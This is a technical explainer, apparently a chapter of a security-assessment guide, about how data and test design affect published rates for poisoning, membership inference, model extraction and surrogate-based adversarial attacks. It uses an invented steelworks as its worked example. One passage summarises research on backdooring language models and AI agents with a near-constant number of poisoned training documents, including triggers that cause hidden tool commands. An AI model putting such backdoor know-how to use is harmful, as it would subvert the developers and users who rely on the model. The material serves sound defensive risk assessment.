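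Even where a theorem guarantees that a misleading input exists, that input may not correspond to any real load of metal. The steelworks can learn more from how much an attack's published success rate varies between datasets. Suppose the invented paper's attack, which succeeded on 95% of pictures of animals and household objects, had succeeded on only 30% of pictures of machine parts against the same type of network. Its success would then clearly depend on the data, and neither figure would be a safe guess for scrap. If it had instead succeeded on 90–95% of pictures in each of five unrelated collections, the steelworks would have little reason to expect its own photographs to be an exception.

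## How data decide whether poisoning and privacy attacks work

At the invented steelworks, one supplier could add about 40 false labels between two retrainings, which would affect only 0.5% of the training loads. Whether that is enough to matter depends on what the other loads look like and what the supplier wants the model to do. Membership inference and model extraction also depend on the data, but for different reasons.

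### Why some datasets resist bad examples

The simplest goal of poisoning is to make a model less accurate overall. Suppose a model uses one feature to classify loads as good or poor, and the two classes are equally common. The model puts the boundary halfway between the class averages. An attacker then adds poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, all labelled "poor" and all with the highest feature value that the system accepts.

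| Class averages | Standard deviation | Errors before | Errors after, highest value 20 | Errors after, highest value 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| +3 and −3 | 2 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 15.9% | 19.9% | 71.0% |

With a limit of 20, the boundary moves by 0.59 to 0.65 in every row, but in the first row hardly any loads lie in the stretch it crosses, so few grades change. With a limit of 40, the results in the last row collapse because the average of the loads labelled "poor" rises above the average of the good ones, so the model swaps the two grades.

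Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, studied the same three properties for linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. They derived an upper limit on the error that even the best possible attack can cause:

error ≤ L + ε·ℓ(S).

Here L is the clean model's average loss on clean data (the penalty that training minimizes), and ε is the number of bad examples divided by the number of clean ones. S is the width of the range of scores the clean model can give to permitted examples, and ℓ is the loss function. For the hinge loss, a common choice, ℓ(S) = 1 + S. If L is 0.05, ε is 0.03 and S is 4, the error cannot exceed 20%. If S is 40, the formula gives a limit of 128%, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 100%.

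Suya and colleagues then ran four leading attacks on several public datasets, again adding 3% of bad examples. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but their success varied greatly between datasets. The table shows the results for a linear support vector machine. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.

| Dataset | Errors before | Increase in errors (percentage points) | Separation ÷ standard deviation | Separation ÷ permitted range |
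|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Census records (Adult) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Emails (Enron) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A model's accuracy before a poisoning attack is a poor guide to how much the attack will harm it. The census model had the highest error rate before the attack and got only slightly worse, while the spam filter's error rate rose from 2.9% to more than a third. For the census data, the two ratios fit the pattern only when calculated from inputs that the clean model classified correctly. Suya and colleagues note that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. Their attacker also knew the training data and the learning algorithm.

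Removing extreme examples before training narrows the permitted range, but this helped only a little on the emails, where the error after the attack fell from 34.8% to 28.8%. The steelworks already has a narrower range because every training example is a photograph of a real load on a real truck. It would lose that advantage if suppliers could upload image files. Its model is also a neural network, and Suya and colleagues have only preliminary results for those, so their formula provides no guarantee for it.

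### How sensitive the published success rates are

A supplier gains from poisoning a model if the model then overrates one particular load, or any load that carries a trigger, but not if the model only becomes less accurate overall. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested both kinds of attack on image classifiers. They first reproduced four published attacks in roughly their original settings, with 100 trials each, and then changed one condition at a time.

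One of the four, feature collision, alters some training images until the network's internal representation of them nearly matches that of a chosen target image. The altered images keep their own label, and the network learns to give the target that label too. The attack worked in 92% of trials. The rate fell to 51% when the victim used data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images. It fell to 7% when the target was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for. A backdoor attack's success rate fell from 69% to 18% against a more widely used network architecture.

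Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested six attacks under the same conditions. With 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 altered and a network trained from scratch, five of the attacks succeeded in less than 3% of trials and the sixth in 26%. Success still depended on the dataset, since one of the five succeeded in 2.3% of trials on CIFAR-10 but 44% on the TinyImageNet dataset.

The mirror-image result matters most for the steelworks because a supplier who wants one load misgraded cannot know exactly how that load will look in the photograph, so an attack tailored to a single image would probably fail. A backdoor triggered by a blue drum in many positions would suit the supplier better, but the drum has to be large enough to see. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that backdoors worked much better with a larger trigger.

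### One poisoning attack on four applications

Suciu and colleagues tested their poisoning attack, StingRay, on an image classifier and three security tools. StingRay is designed to make a model misclassify one target while leaving the model's other results almost unchanged. The attacker takes training examples that resemble the target but already have the desired label, and copies some of the target's features into them. To hide a malicious app, for instance, the attacker would publish harmless apps that request a few of the same permissions.

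The attacker in these tests knew everything about the model but could not choose the labels. The fifth column gives percentages of the training set, calculated from the sizes that Suciu and colleagues report.

| What the model predicts | Who or what decides the label | Can the attacker add records? | What the attacker can change | Most records poisoned | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a picture shows | People who look at it | Yes | Pixels, slightly | 64 (0.13%) | 70% |
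| Whether an Android app is malicious | Antivirus programs | Yes | Features of harmless apps | 425 (0.5%) | 50% |
| Whether criminals will exploit a software flaw | Whether an exploit is known | No | Tweets about the flaw | 20 (0.8%) | 6% |
| Whether an organisation will suffer a data breach | Published breach reports | No | Reports of malicious activity | 50 (4.4%) | 34% |

The picture classifier was the easiest of these applications to poison, although the attacker had the smallest share of its data, so the percentages alone are a poor way to rank the applications by vulnerability. The classifier was easy to poison partly because the attacker supplied the altered pictures in a final update to an already trained network, which gave them more influence than their 0.13% share suggests.

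Which features the attacker could change seems to matter more. Against the exploit predictor, whose database features stay fixed, the attack usually ran out of records before it succeeded. The four applications differ in too many ways to prove this, but two of them allow cleaner internal comparisons. In the breach predictor, the attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence only some of the features based on past activity, and 63% of the time without that limit. In the malware detector, limiting the attacker to features in the app's manifest, about 40% of the total, cut the success rate from 50% to 32%.

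The attacker's inability to choose labels protected the malware detector's owners less than they might hope. Suciu and colleagues submitted altered apps to VirusTotal, the antivirus service that had supplied the detector's labels. Among apps whose originals VirusTotal still labeled harmless, it also labeled 89% of the altered versions harmless. Keeping the detector's features secret helped more. At most 12% of attacks worked when the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of the features.

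The steelworks most resembles the malware detector, because suppliers constantly add new records and control much of their content. Suppliers can also influence the label by disputing a grade, an advantage StingRay did not have.

### Why the number of bad examples can matter more than their share

Researchers usually express the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues held this percentage at 1% and varied the size of the training set. The success rates followed no consistent trend, so they doubted that the percentage was meaningful.

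Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stayed roughly constant as the model and its training data grew. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, as developers commonly do. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The backdoored models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

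Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Someone who took the first percentage as the requirement would have expected an attack on the largest model to need about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times as many as it did. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

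A linear model suggests one reason. Suppose it learns from one load at a time, and a feature b is 1 if the load includes a blue drum and 0 if not. Each load changes the weight of b by an amount proportional to b, so a load without a blue drum doesn't change that weight. After one pass through the data, the weight depends mainly on how many loads had a blue drum and hardly at all on how many did not. Clean examples can therefore weaken a backdoor only if they contain something like the trigger. If honest suppliers also brought blue drums, their correctly labelled loads would counteract the change in the weight.

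The argument doesn't extend to general damage, because there every clean example helps offset the poisoned ones. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that their ability to predict clean text worsened roughly as a power of the corrupted share. An assessor should therefore estimate what percentage of the training data an attacker could corrupt if the goal is to degrade the model, and how many examples if the goal is to plant a backdoor.

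The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies widely between settings. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples, or 4.2% of a small fine-tuning set, produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden commands to its tools. That backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and formed regularly only with about 1,000 or more.

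Adding clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 600 poisoned examples had little effect on two small language models when mixed with up to 1,000 clean ones, but a strong effect when mixed with 20,000. The runs with more clean data also trained for more steps, which may explain some of the difference.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching language. They did not establish whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and in a smaller experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour through those later stages and found that it was much weaker when they used less poison. Because they kept the size of the training set fixed,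 the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data fell together, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

None of these thresholds applies to scrap photographs, but the reasoning about counts does. Suppose a backdoor in the steelworks' model needed 100 mislabelled loads. One supplier with 39 loads a quarter would have enough by the third retraining if the steelworks accepted every dispute and kept the old records. Buying another 8,000 correctly labelled loads without blue drums would halve the supplier's share of the data but might do nothing to stop the attack.

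The steelworks would probably not notice the backdoor from its accuracy figures. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors planted in simple image classifiers worked at least 96.7% of the time. On handwritten digits, accuracy on clean images changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

### Forty loads in a rare grade

Even where the share of false labels does matter, it may need to be measured within one class rather than across the whole training set. Suppose 160 of the steelworks' 8,000 training loads belong to a premium grade, and the supplier gets 40 poor loads recorded as premium too. The false labels are 0.5% of the whole set but 20% of the 200 loads recorded as premium.

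If the supplier's 40 falsely labelled loads are all shredded cable, and the training set has only ten correctly labelled loads of it, the false labels outnumber the true ones four to one. A model that grades a load by comparing it with the most similar past loads would overrate shredded cable almost every time, while its grades for everything else stayed the same. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes attacks like this, which harm one group of inputs and leave the rest unaffected. The paper finds them hard to defend against because the bad examples are few and look ordinary.

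*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested many groups within each dataset and found that some were much easier to poison than others. In datasets with well-separated classes, a group's vulnerability depended mostly on its own properties, such as its position relative to the rest of the data. So a steelworks whose grades are easy to tell apart could still be vulnerable to poisoning aimed at one kind of scrap.

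Published poisoning rates also use different denominators. For some attacks, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) counts poisoned examples as a share of the target class only. With 10% of that class poisoned, one attack succeeded 48% of the time and another less than 2%. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, 10% of one class is 1% of the dataset, so a reader who missed the definition would overestimate the number of poisoned examples tenfold. When classes are very unequal, poisoning a small share of the whole dataset can be enough. *RPP* (2026) reports a backdoor that worked more than 95% of the time with 0.3% of an extremely unbalanced dataset poisoned.

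The engineers at the steelworks can get the relevant numbers by counting the disputed labels in their own records for each supplier, grade and kind of scrap. A total for the whole training set would hide the count for shredded cable.

### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference works because models often overfit, meaning they do better on their training data than on new data. Suppose the steelworks' model grades 99% of its training loads correctly but only 90% of new ones. A dealer who knows a load's correct grade could guess that the load was in the training set whenever the model grades it correctly.

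If half the loads in question were in the training set, this guess is right (99% + 10%) / 2 = 54.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If the model were right on only 60% of new loads, the guess would be right 69.5% of the time. If the model were equally accurate on training loads and new loads, the guess would be no better than a coin toss. The result also depends on how many of the loads were in the training set. With the original accuracy gap and only one load in ten from the training set, just 10.9% of the loads the dealer picked out would be members.

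A small training set, many passes through the same examples and repeated records tend to increase overfitting. An attack that succeeded on a model trained on a few hundred records may therefore fail on one trained on millions. Even if a model treats training records and new ones similarly on average, it may memorise one very unusual load, and an attacker who sees the model's confidence as well as its grade can exploit that. The steelworks' invoices, however, show only the grade, and a dealer rarely has a rival's load to submit.

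The published success rate also depends on how the researchers chose the records that were not in the training set. Suppose all the training photographs were taken before the steelworks installed a brighter camera and all the others were taken after. A program that measured only brightness would separate the two groups almost perfectly without using the model, so a high success rate would not show that the model had revealed anything.

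Membership inference attacks try to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. Some evaluations of these attacks on language models took the members from text written before the model's training cutoff and the non-members from later text. The later text mentioned newer dates and events, so part of the attacks' apparent success came from telling old text from new. When researchers drew both groups at random from the same source, many of the attacks did little better than guessing. An assessor reading such a paper should check whether the two groups differ in age or origin, and whether anyone tried to tell them apart without the model.

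### Copying a model with the right inputs

A copy made by model extraction is reliable only for inputs like those the attacker submitted. Suppose a competitor could send any image to the steelworks' model and chose random noise. If the model gave 99% of those images one grade and the rest another, each answer would carry about 0.08 bits of information. If the competitor instead sent photographs of real scrap, spread evenly over five grades, each answer would carry up to 2.3 bits, nearly 30 times as much, and would help show how the model grades scrap.

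Public images may be enough to copy a model that recognises animals or household objects, because they resemble its real inputs. Outsiders have more trouble finding substitutes for images of scrap loads, medical scans or readings from a particular plant. The success rate also depends on the inputs used to measure it, since a copy that agrees with the original on 95% of public images could agree far less often on the deployment's own inputs.

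Scrap suppliers do have the right inputs. A competing steelworks that persuaded 20 of them to share photographs and invoices would collect 780 graded loads between two retrainings. But it presumably has its own inspectors. If they could grade a photograph for 5 euros, 8,000 labels would cost 40,000 euros, and the steelworks would get correct grades without copying another company's mistakes.

Those mistakes are what a supplier planning to cheat would find most useful. The supplier also needs the copy to be accurate only for the kinds of scrap it sells, and 39 invoices may cover those much better than they cover everything the steelworks buys.

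## What attacks on a substitute model can and cannot show

A supplier with even a rough copy of the steelworks' model, called a surrogate, could test arrangements on it privately, where failures have no consequences. The steelworks' engineers can also run tests on a surrogate, and they can check the results against the real model. Many published attacks rest on surrogate tests. Their success rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on how the researchers built the surrogate and what they counted as success.

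### How to build and test a surrogate attack

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) describes the usual method. The attacker trains a surrogate model on whatever suitable data are available and runs a white-box attack on it, which is possible because the attacker owns the surrogate and can compute its gradients. The attacker then submits the resulting inputs to the target model. In earlier studies, about 30–70% of these inputs also fooled the target.

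An assessor can follow the same recipe with a few precautions.

1. Train the surrogate using only what the deployment's attacker would know, as recorded on the access worksheet.
2. Choose test inputs that both models classify correctly before any change.
3. Alter each input to make the surrogate misclassify it, changing only what the attacker could change.
4. Submit the altered inputs to the target without adjusting them further, and count its errors.

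Without the second step, a target that misgrades 10% of unaltered loads would make a worthless attack look 10% successful. The success rate in the last step needs a clear denominator. Suppose the engineers alter 200 inputs, 160 of them fool the surrogate, and 40 of those fool the target. The success rate is 20% of all 200 inputs, but 25% of the 160 that a supplier would have used after checking them on the surrogate.

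### Why inputs crafted on one model fool another

Demontis and colleagues explained much of the variation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), using the gradients of the two models. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer, and its gradient g points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises it fastest. If an attacker changes an input x by δ, the target's loss becomes approximately

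loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g_target.

The attacker doesn't know the target's gradient and therefore follows the surrogate's. For a change of L₂ size e, this means δ = e · g_surrogate / ‖g_surrogate‖, where ‖g‖ is the length, or norm, of g. Substituting this into the first formula gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ e × ‖g_target‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the target's gradient has norm 2, e is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.3, the loss rises by 0.3. An attacker with full knowledge of the target would follow its own gradient, which makes the cosine 1 and the rise 1.0.

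Whether a rise of 0.3 is enough depends on how confident the target was. Suppose the target chooses between two grades and gives the correct one a probability of 80%. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, as is usual, a rise of 0.3 lowers the probability to 59% and the attack fails, while a rise of 1.0 lowers it to 29% and the attack succeeds. By the same approximation, the attacker with the surrogate would need a change of about 0.78 to reach 50%, compared with 0.24 for the attacker with full knowledge.

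A cosine of 0.3 is far higher than chance would produce, because models trained for the same task share some of their weaknesses. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of around 0.003.

The formula also explains why swapping the surrogate and the target changes the success rate, a finding that puzzled earlier researchers. The swap leaves the cosine unchanged, but the norm is always that of the attacked model's gradient. If the surrogate in the example had a gradient of norm 0.5, inputs crafted on the target would raise the surrogate's loss by only 0.075.

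*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) lists how much the surrogate's loss varies as a third factor, taken from Demontis and colleagues. If retraining the surrogate would noticeably change its loss surface, an attacker may be exploiting a quirk of one surrogate that the target lacks.

The approximation holds only for small changes, and the cosine differs from one input to the next. Still, engineers who have both models can compute the cosine on their own photographs. An average close to zero would be a sign that their surrogate is a poor stand-in for the other model.

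### When the surrogate sees only part of the input

The formula assumes that both models receive the same numbers, but a real attacker may not know exactly what the target receives. Suciu and colleagues tested this case on a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy. They ran 11 experiments of 100 attacks each, using a well-known method that alters the most influential pixels. To imitate an attacker who doesn't know a camera's field of view, they trimmed the border from the surrogate's images, crafted the attack on what was left, and restored the border before giving the images to the target.

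| What the attacker had | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of features missing | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of features missing | 86% | 7% |
| A network with one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| A network with narrower final layers | 82% | 20% |
| 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of all 100 attempts. (A three-pixel border makes up about 38% of a 28-by-28-pixel digit image, so the 32% may be slightly too low.) With so few attempts, the difference between 3% and 7% could easily be chance, but the drop from 80% could not.

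The attackers would have had no warning of these failures. In four of the five weaker settings, they did better on their own surrogate than the attacker with full knowledge did on the target. A high success rate on the surrogate may mean only that the surrogate is easy to fool.

Limits on what the attacker could change had a more uneven effect. An attacker who knew everything but could alter only 18% of the image fooled the target 4% of the time. The rate was 34% when the attacker could alter 41% of the image, and 80% when the attacker could alter 62%, the same as with no limit.

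An earlier study of the same attack reported success above 80% with a surrogate. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the earlier study's attacker enlarged the training set, which produced a closer copy of the target. A published rate can therefore depend on a surrogate the deployment's attacker could not build. The scrap supplier, for instance, doesn't know how the steelworks' software crops the photograph, and the border experiment suggests this alone could ruin an attack that depends on precise details.

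### Varying the data, the architecture and the class balance

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) had trouble choosing a surrogate when they tried to attack the services of large IT companies, because they didn't know where the training data came from, which architecture the models used, or how common each class was in training. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* presents the test they then built, in which each of these three conditions can match or differ between the surrogate and the target, giving eight cases.

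The tasks were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of pictures from Bing and another from Google, and removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures. On each set they trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) at four class balances, from equal classes to a 20/80 split, which made 24 models per task. For each of seven attacks, they used every model as the surrogate against all 24. Tests of six simple edits, such as blurring, brought the total to 12,960.

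Architecture made the clearest difference. Attacks worked best in the four cases where the surrogate and target shared an architecture, whether or not their data source and balance matched, and almost always failed in the other four. On the task of telling men from women, the most effective attack, which was designed for transferability, had a success rate close to 100% in half of the eight cases.

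The researchers fine-tuned standard networks, so models with the same architecture may also have started from the same public parameters, which may explain part of the advantage.

How well attacks transferred also depended on the task. They transferred poorly between models that distinguished bicycles from motorbikes almost perfectly, and well between models that distinguished men from women, which made more mistakes. Alecci and colleagues suggest that less accurate models are easier to attack from outside, although three tasks are too few to establish this.

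When one class made up 20% of the target's training set, the best attack reliably got pictures of that class past the target, but pictures of the majority class were very hard to disguise. If poor loads are the minority at the steelworks, a tester should report the attack's success rate on them separately. A supplier wants to pass off poor loads as good, and in a combined figure a low success rate on good loads could mask a high one on poor loads.

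The evidence about data sources is weaker. The paper compares attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Both involve a mismatch, so the comparison doesn't measure what an attacker loses by having data from a different source. It also reports a significant difference for cats and dogs (p = 0.01), although it describes those two distributions as almost overlapping.

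Simple image edits sometimes beat attacks computed on a surrogate. Alecci and colleagues compared each of the six simple edits with each of the seven attacks in all eight cases, and the simple edit won 24–30% of the time, depending on the task. It won most often when the surrogate and target had different architectures. The most effective edit covered part of the picture with a black square, which requires no surrogate. A test of surrogate attacks should include a few such edits for comparison, because an attacker has no reason to train a surrogate if the resulting attack does no better than a black square.

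Work on these conditions has continued. *DUMB and DUMBer* (2025), a follow-up, examines whether adversarial training is worthwhile in the real world. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) examines the same question for detectors of faked images.

Researchers disagree about what makes a good surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates produce attacks that transfer better. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on commercial computer-vision services, Mao and colleagues found that simpler surrogates were not necessarily better and that no architecture was best overall. Alecci and colleagues agree with them about simplicity, but measure it by the number of parameters. By that measure, ResNet18 (11 million) is simpler than AlexNet (61 million), even though ResNet18 has more layers. Simplicity or popularity is not a good reason for an assessor to rely on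 a single surrogate.

### How the test conditions change the result

The size of the permitted change can matter more than any property of the models. Most studies let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels and count any wrong answer as a success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that such large changes can damage the picture. A damaged picture may cause errors in many models even if they share no particular weakness.

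The researchers crafted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on three other networks, using 500 images that every model had already classified correctly. The table compares the best of seven attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a basic gradient attack, and gives rates averaged over the three targets.

| Permitted change per pixel | Attacker's goal | Best attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
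| 16 levels | Any wrong class | 71.9% | 6.2% |
| 4 levels | Any wrong class | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| 16 levels | One chosen class | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 levels | One chosen class | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Both attacks still fooled the surrogate at least 95% of the time under all four conditions, so the drop came from reduced transferability, not weaker attacks. Alecci and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, almost five times the 16-level limit, so damage to the pictures could explain some of their highest rates.

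The last two rows are closer to what a scrap supplier wants, because a wrong grade that is too low would cost the supplier money. But the attacks in those rows had to meet a stricter standard than a supplier needs, because the models chose among many kinds of object and the attacker had to obtain one particular answer. A supplier would accept any grade higher than the correct one.

Architecture also does not fully explain whether an attack transfers from one model to another. Wang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one, each time using the other as the surrogate. With the smaller input change, no attack fooled the robust network more than 2.2% of the time or the ordinary one more than 6.4%. The two networks had the same architecture but had learned to rely on different features.

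Defences of the same kind can share weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested purifiers, programs that clean an image before the classifier sees it. A simple attack built on one purifier got past eight others 80.4% of the time on average, with pixel changes of at most 4 levels. The surrogate and target used the same classifier, so an attacker who didn't know the classifier would probably do worse. Even so, attackers may not need access to the particular purifier a company buys.

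A low transfer rate can also mean that the target is hard to fool with any attack. To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the target. One robust classifier misclassified 13.6% of images crafted on another robust classifier. A white-box attack fooled it only 42.0% of the time, so the transferred attack succeeded about a third as often as the attack with full knowledge.

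*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger comparison of nine attacks across 181 models, some with defences and some without. Attacks were more successful when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, attacks built on undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points more than attacks built on the best defended surrogate on one dataset, and 25 points more on another.

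Against defended targets, even the least effective defended surrogate did better than the undefended ones, by an average of 4.6 and 1.7 points. Small differences can still matter when the total loss is small. Fenaux and colleagues estimate that benchmarks using only undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. If the steelworks' model had gone through adversarial training and such a test showed a loss of 2 points, the true loss could be as high as about 7.5 points.

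### Whether similarity between models can replace a test

It would save work if an assessor could measure how similar two models are and predict from that how well attacks transfer between them. One popular measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs. The assessor feeds n inputs to both networks and records the activations, the numbers that a chosen layer produces. For each network, these give an n-by-n matrix showing how alike the layer makes each pair of inputs. If K and L are the two matrices, computed from activations from which the average has been subtracted, then

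CKA = sum of Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer produces one number per load, and network A gives three loads the values −1, 0 and 1. If network B gives them 1, 0 and −1, its CKA with A is 1, because B arranges the loads in the same way with the signs reversed. If network C gives them 1, −2 and 1, its CKA with A is 0, because C gives the first and last loads the same value, while A puts them furthest apart.

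Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, calculated CKA similarity for all pairs of 20 public image networks. The scores for whole networks ranged from 0.32 to 0.57 and averaged 0.45. They tested four kinds of correlation between similarity and the success of transferred attacks, and none held consistently across networks and attacks. Their own similarity measure, which compares only layers at similar depths, did no better.

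A decision tree seemed more promising. Its task was to predict the success rate for pairs outside its training data, using the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network.

| Attacks | Predictions within one percentage point | Change in squared error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, chosen class | 96% | 99% lower |
| Black-box, any wrong class | 74% | 95% lower |
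| White-box, chosen class | 3% | 15% higher |
| White-box, any wrong class | 4% | 34% higher |

The first two rows do not show that similarity predicts success. The unseen pairs came from the same 20 networks as the training pairs, and the number of layers largely identifies a network, so the tree could have learned which networks were easy to fool without using similarity. The experiment also didn't test any network outside those 20, and a company's own model would be outside them.

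Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time against the network they were crafted on, but several succeeded 92–94% of the time against other networks. One would expect the reverse, so these rates need independent confirmation before anyone uses them to estimate risk.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, because CKA describes how networks represent unaltered inputs, while the formula of Demontis and colleagues depends on how the networks' losses respond to small changes in the input. Two networks could group photographs of scrap in the same way and still have gradients that point in different directions. The cosine between gradients is more relevant, but Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot be computed through steps such as JPEG compression and becomes unstable when a defence involves randomness. Their alternative marks each pixel as sensitive or insensitive and compares the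 resulting maps.

Cox and Bunzel use CKA more modestly, to choose surrogates. Nobody can test every surrogate an attacker might build, and two similar surrogates may reveal the same weaknesses. They therefore propose testing with more than two surrogates, including at least one very similar to the target and at least one very different from it. As starting points, they suggest a CKA of at least 0.55 for the similar surrogate and at most 0.35 for the different one.

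The proposal comes without an experiment, and the thresholds may be hard to meet. Among the 20 networks, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, so both thresholds are two standard deviations from the average. If the scores were normally distributed, only about 2% of pairs would meet each threshold. For any one target, the 19 other networks would include a similar enough surrogate less than half the time, and likewise for a different enough one. Picking the most and least similar models available would be more practical.

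Diversity is still a sensible aim, but a similarity score cannot replace testing the altered inputs on the deployed model. To calculate CKA, engineers have to run that model on a set of inputs and read its internal activations. Engineers who can do that could also submit the altered inputs and count the errors. A similarity score might save time if a company had to narrow down dozens of candidate models, but only if it had first been shown to predict success for models outside the original set.

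### Why successes and failures do not count equally

If an input crafted on a substitute model fools the target model, the target has the weakness, regardless of why the input worked or how similar the two models are. An assessor still has to show that the attacker could produce the input and that the wrong output would get through the rest of the system.

A failed attack proves much less, because another surrogate might have worked. In tests by Wang and colleagues, PGD fooled ordinary networks 6.2% of the time when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. With a robust Swin-B network as the surrogate, the same attack with the same 16-level limit succeeded 78.5% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first surrogate would have underestimated the danger more than tenfold.

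Testing more inputs does not solve this problem. As with the random audits, if none of 300 altered loads succeeded, the success rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, but that bound would apply only to that attack, crafted on that surrogate.

A failed white-box attack on the deployed model is better evidence of robustness than a failed surrogate attack. Someone with the model's own gradients can do everything someone with a surrogate can, so if a thorough white-box search fails, surrogate attacks will usually fail too. The exception is a defence that only makes the gradients useless. The model may then resist a white-box gradient attack but not inputs crafted on a surrogate, so the engineers should try both.

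Katzir and Elovici argue that success rates overstate the danger of surrogate attacks, because an attacker cannot tell beforehand whether a particular input will work. They trained a surrogate and 100 target models to read digits, using the same architecture, training data and algorithm and varying only the random starting parameters. They then altered each of 1,000 images in 100 ways and measured the share of targets that each altered image fooled. The standard deviation of this share averaged 0.02 among alterations of the same image, compared with 0.18 across all altered images. Success therefore depended more on the original image than on the alteration. Different starting parameters alone could determine whether a target was fooled.

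Katzir and Elovici say that someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport might not accept even a 20% risk of failure. But the scrap supplier breaks even at a 5% success rate if failure costs nothing extra, so the supplier doesn't need to know which attempts will work.

The steelworks could change this by dropping any supplier it catches manipulating loads. Suppose 30% of prepared loads earn the better grade, inspectors recognise the manipulation in 5% of the rest, and being dropped costs the supplier 20,000 euros. On average, each attempt then brings in 300 euros but costs 50 euros to prepare and 700 euros in penalties (0.7 × 0.05 × 20,000), so the supplier loses 450 euros per load.

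Without such a penalty, the engineers might build three surrogates to represent attackers with different resources. They alter 200 poor loads that all the models graded correctly, using only changes a supplier could make. The results below are invented, and percentages are of the 200 loads.

| Training data for the surrogate | Fools the surrogate | Fools the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier's 39 graded loads | 95% | 2% |
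| 780 graded loads pooled by 20 suppliers | 90% | 9% |
| The steelworks' own 8,000 loads, after a leak | 85% | 31% |

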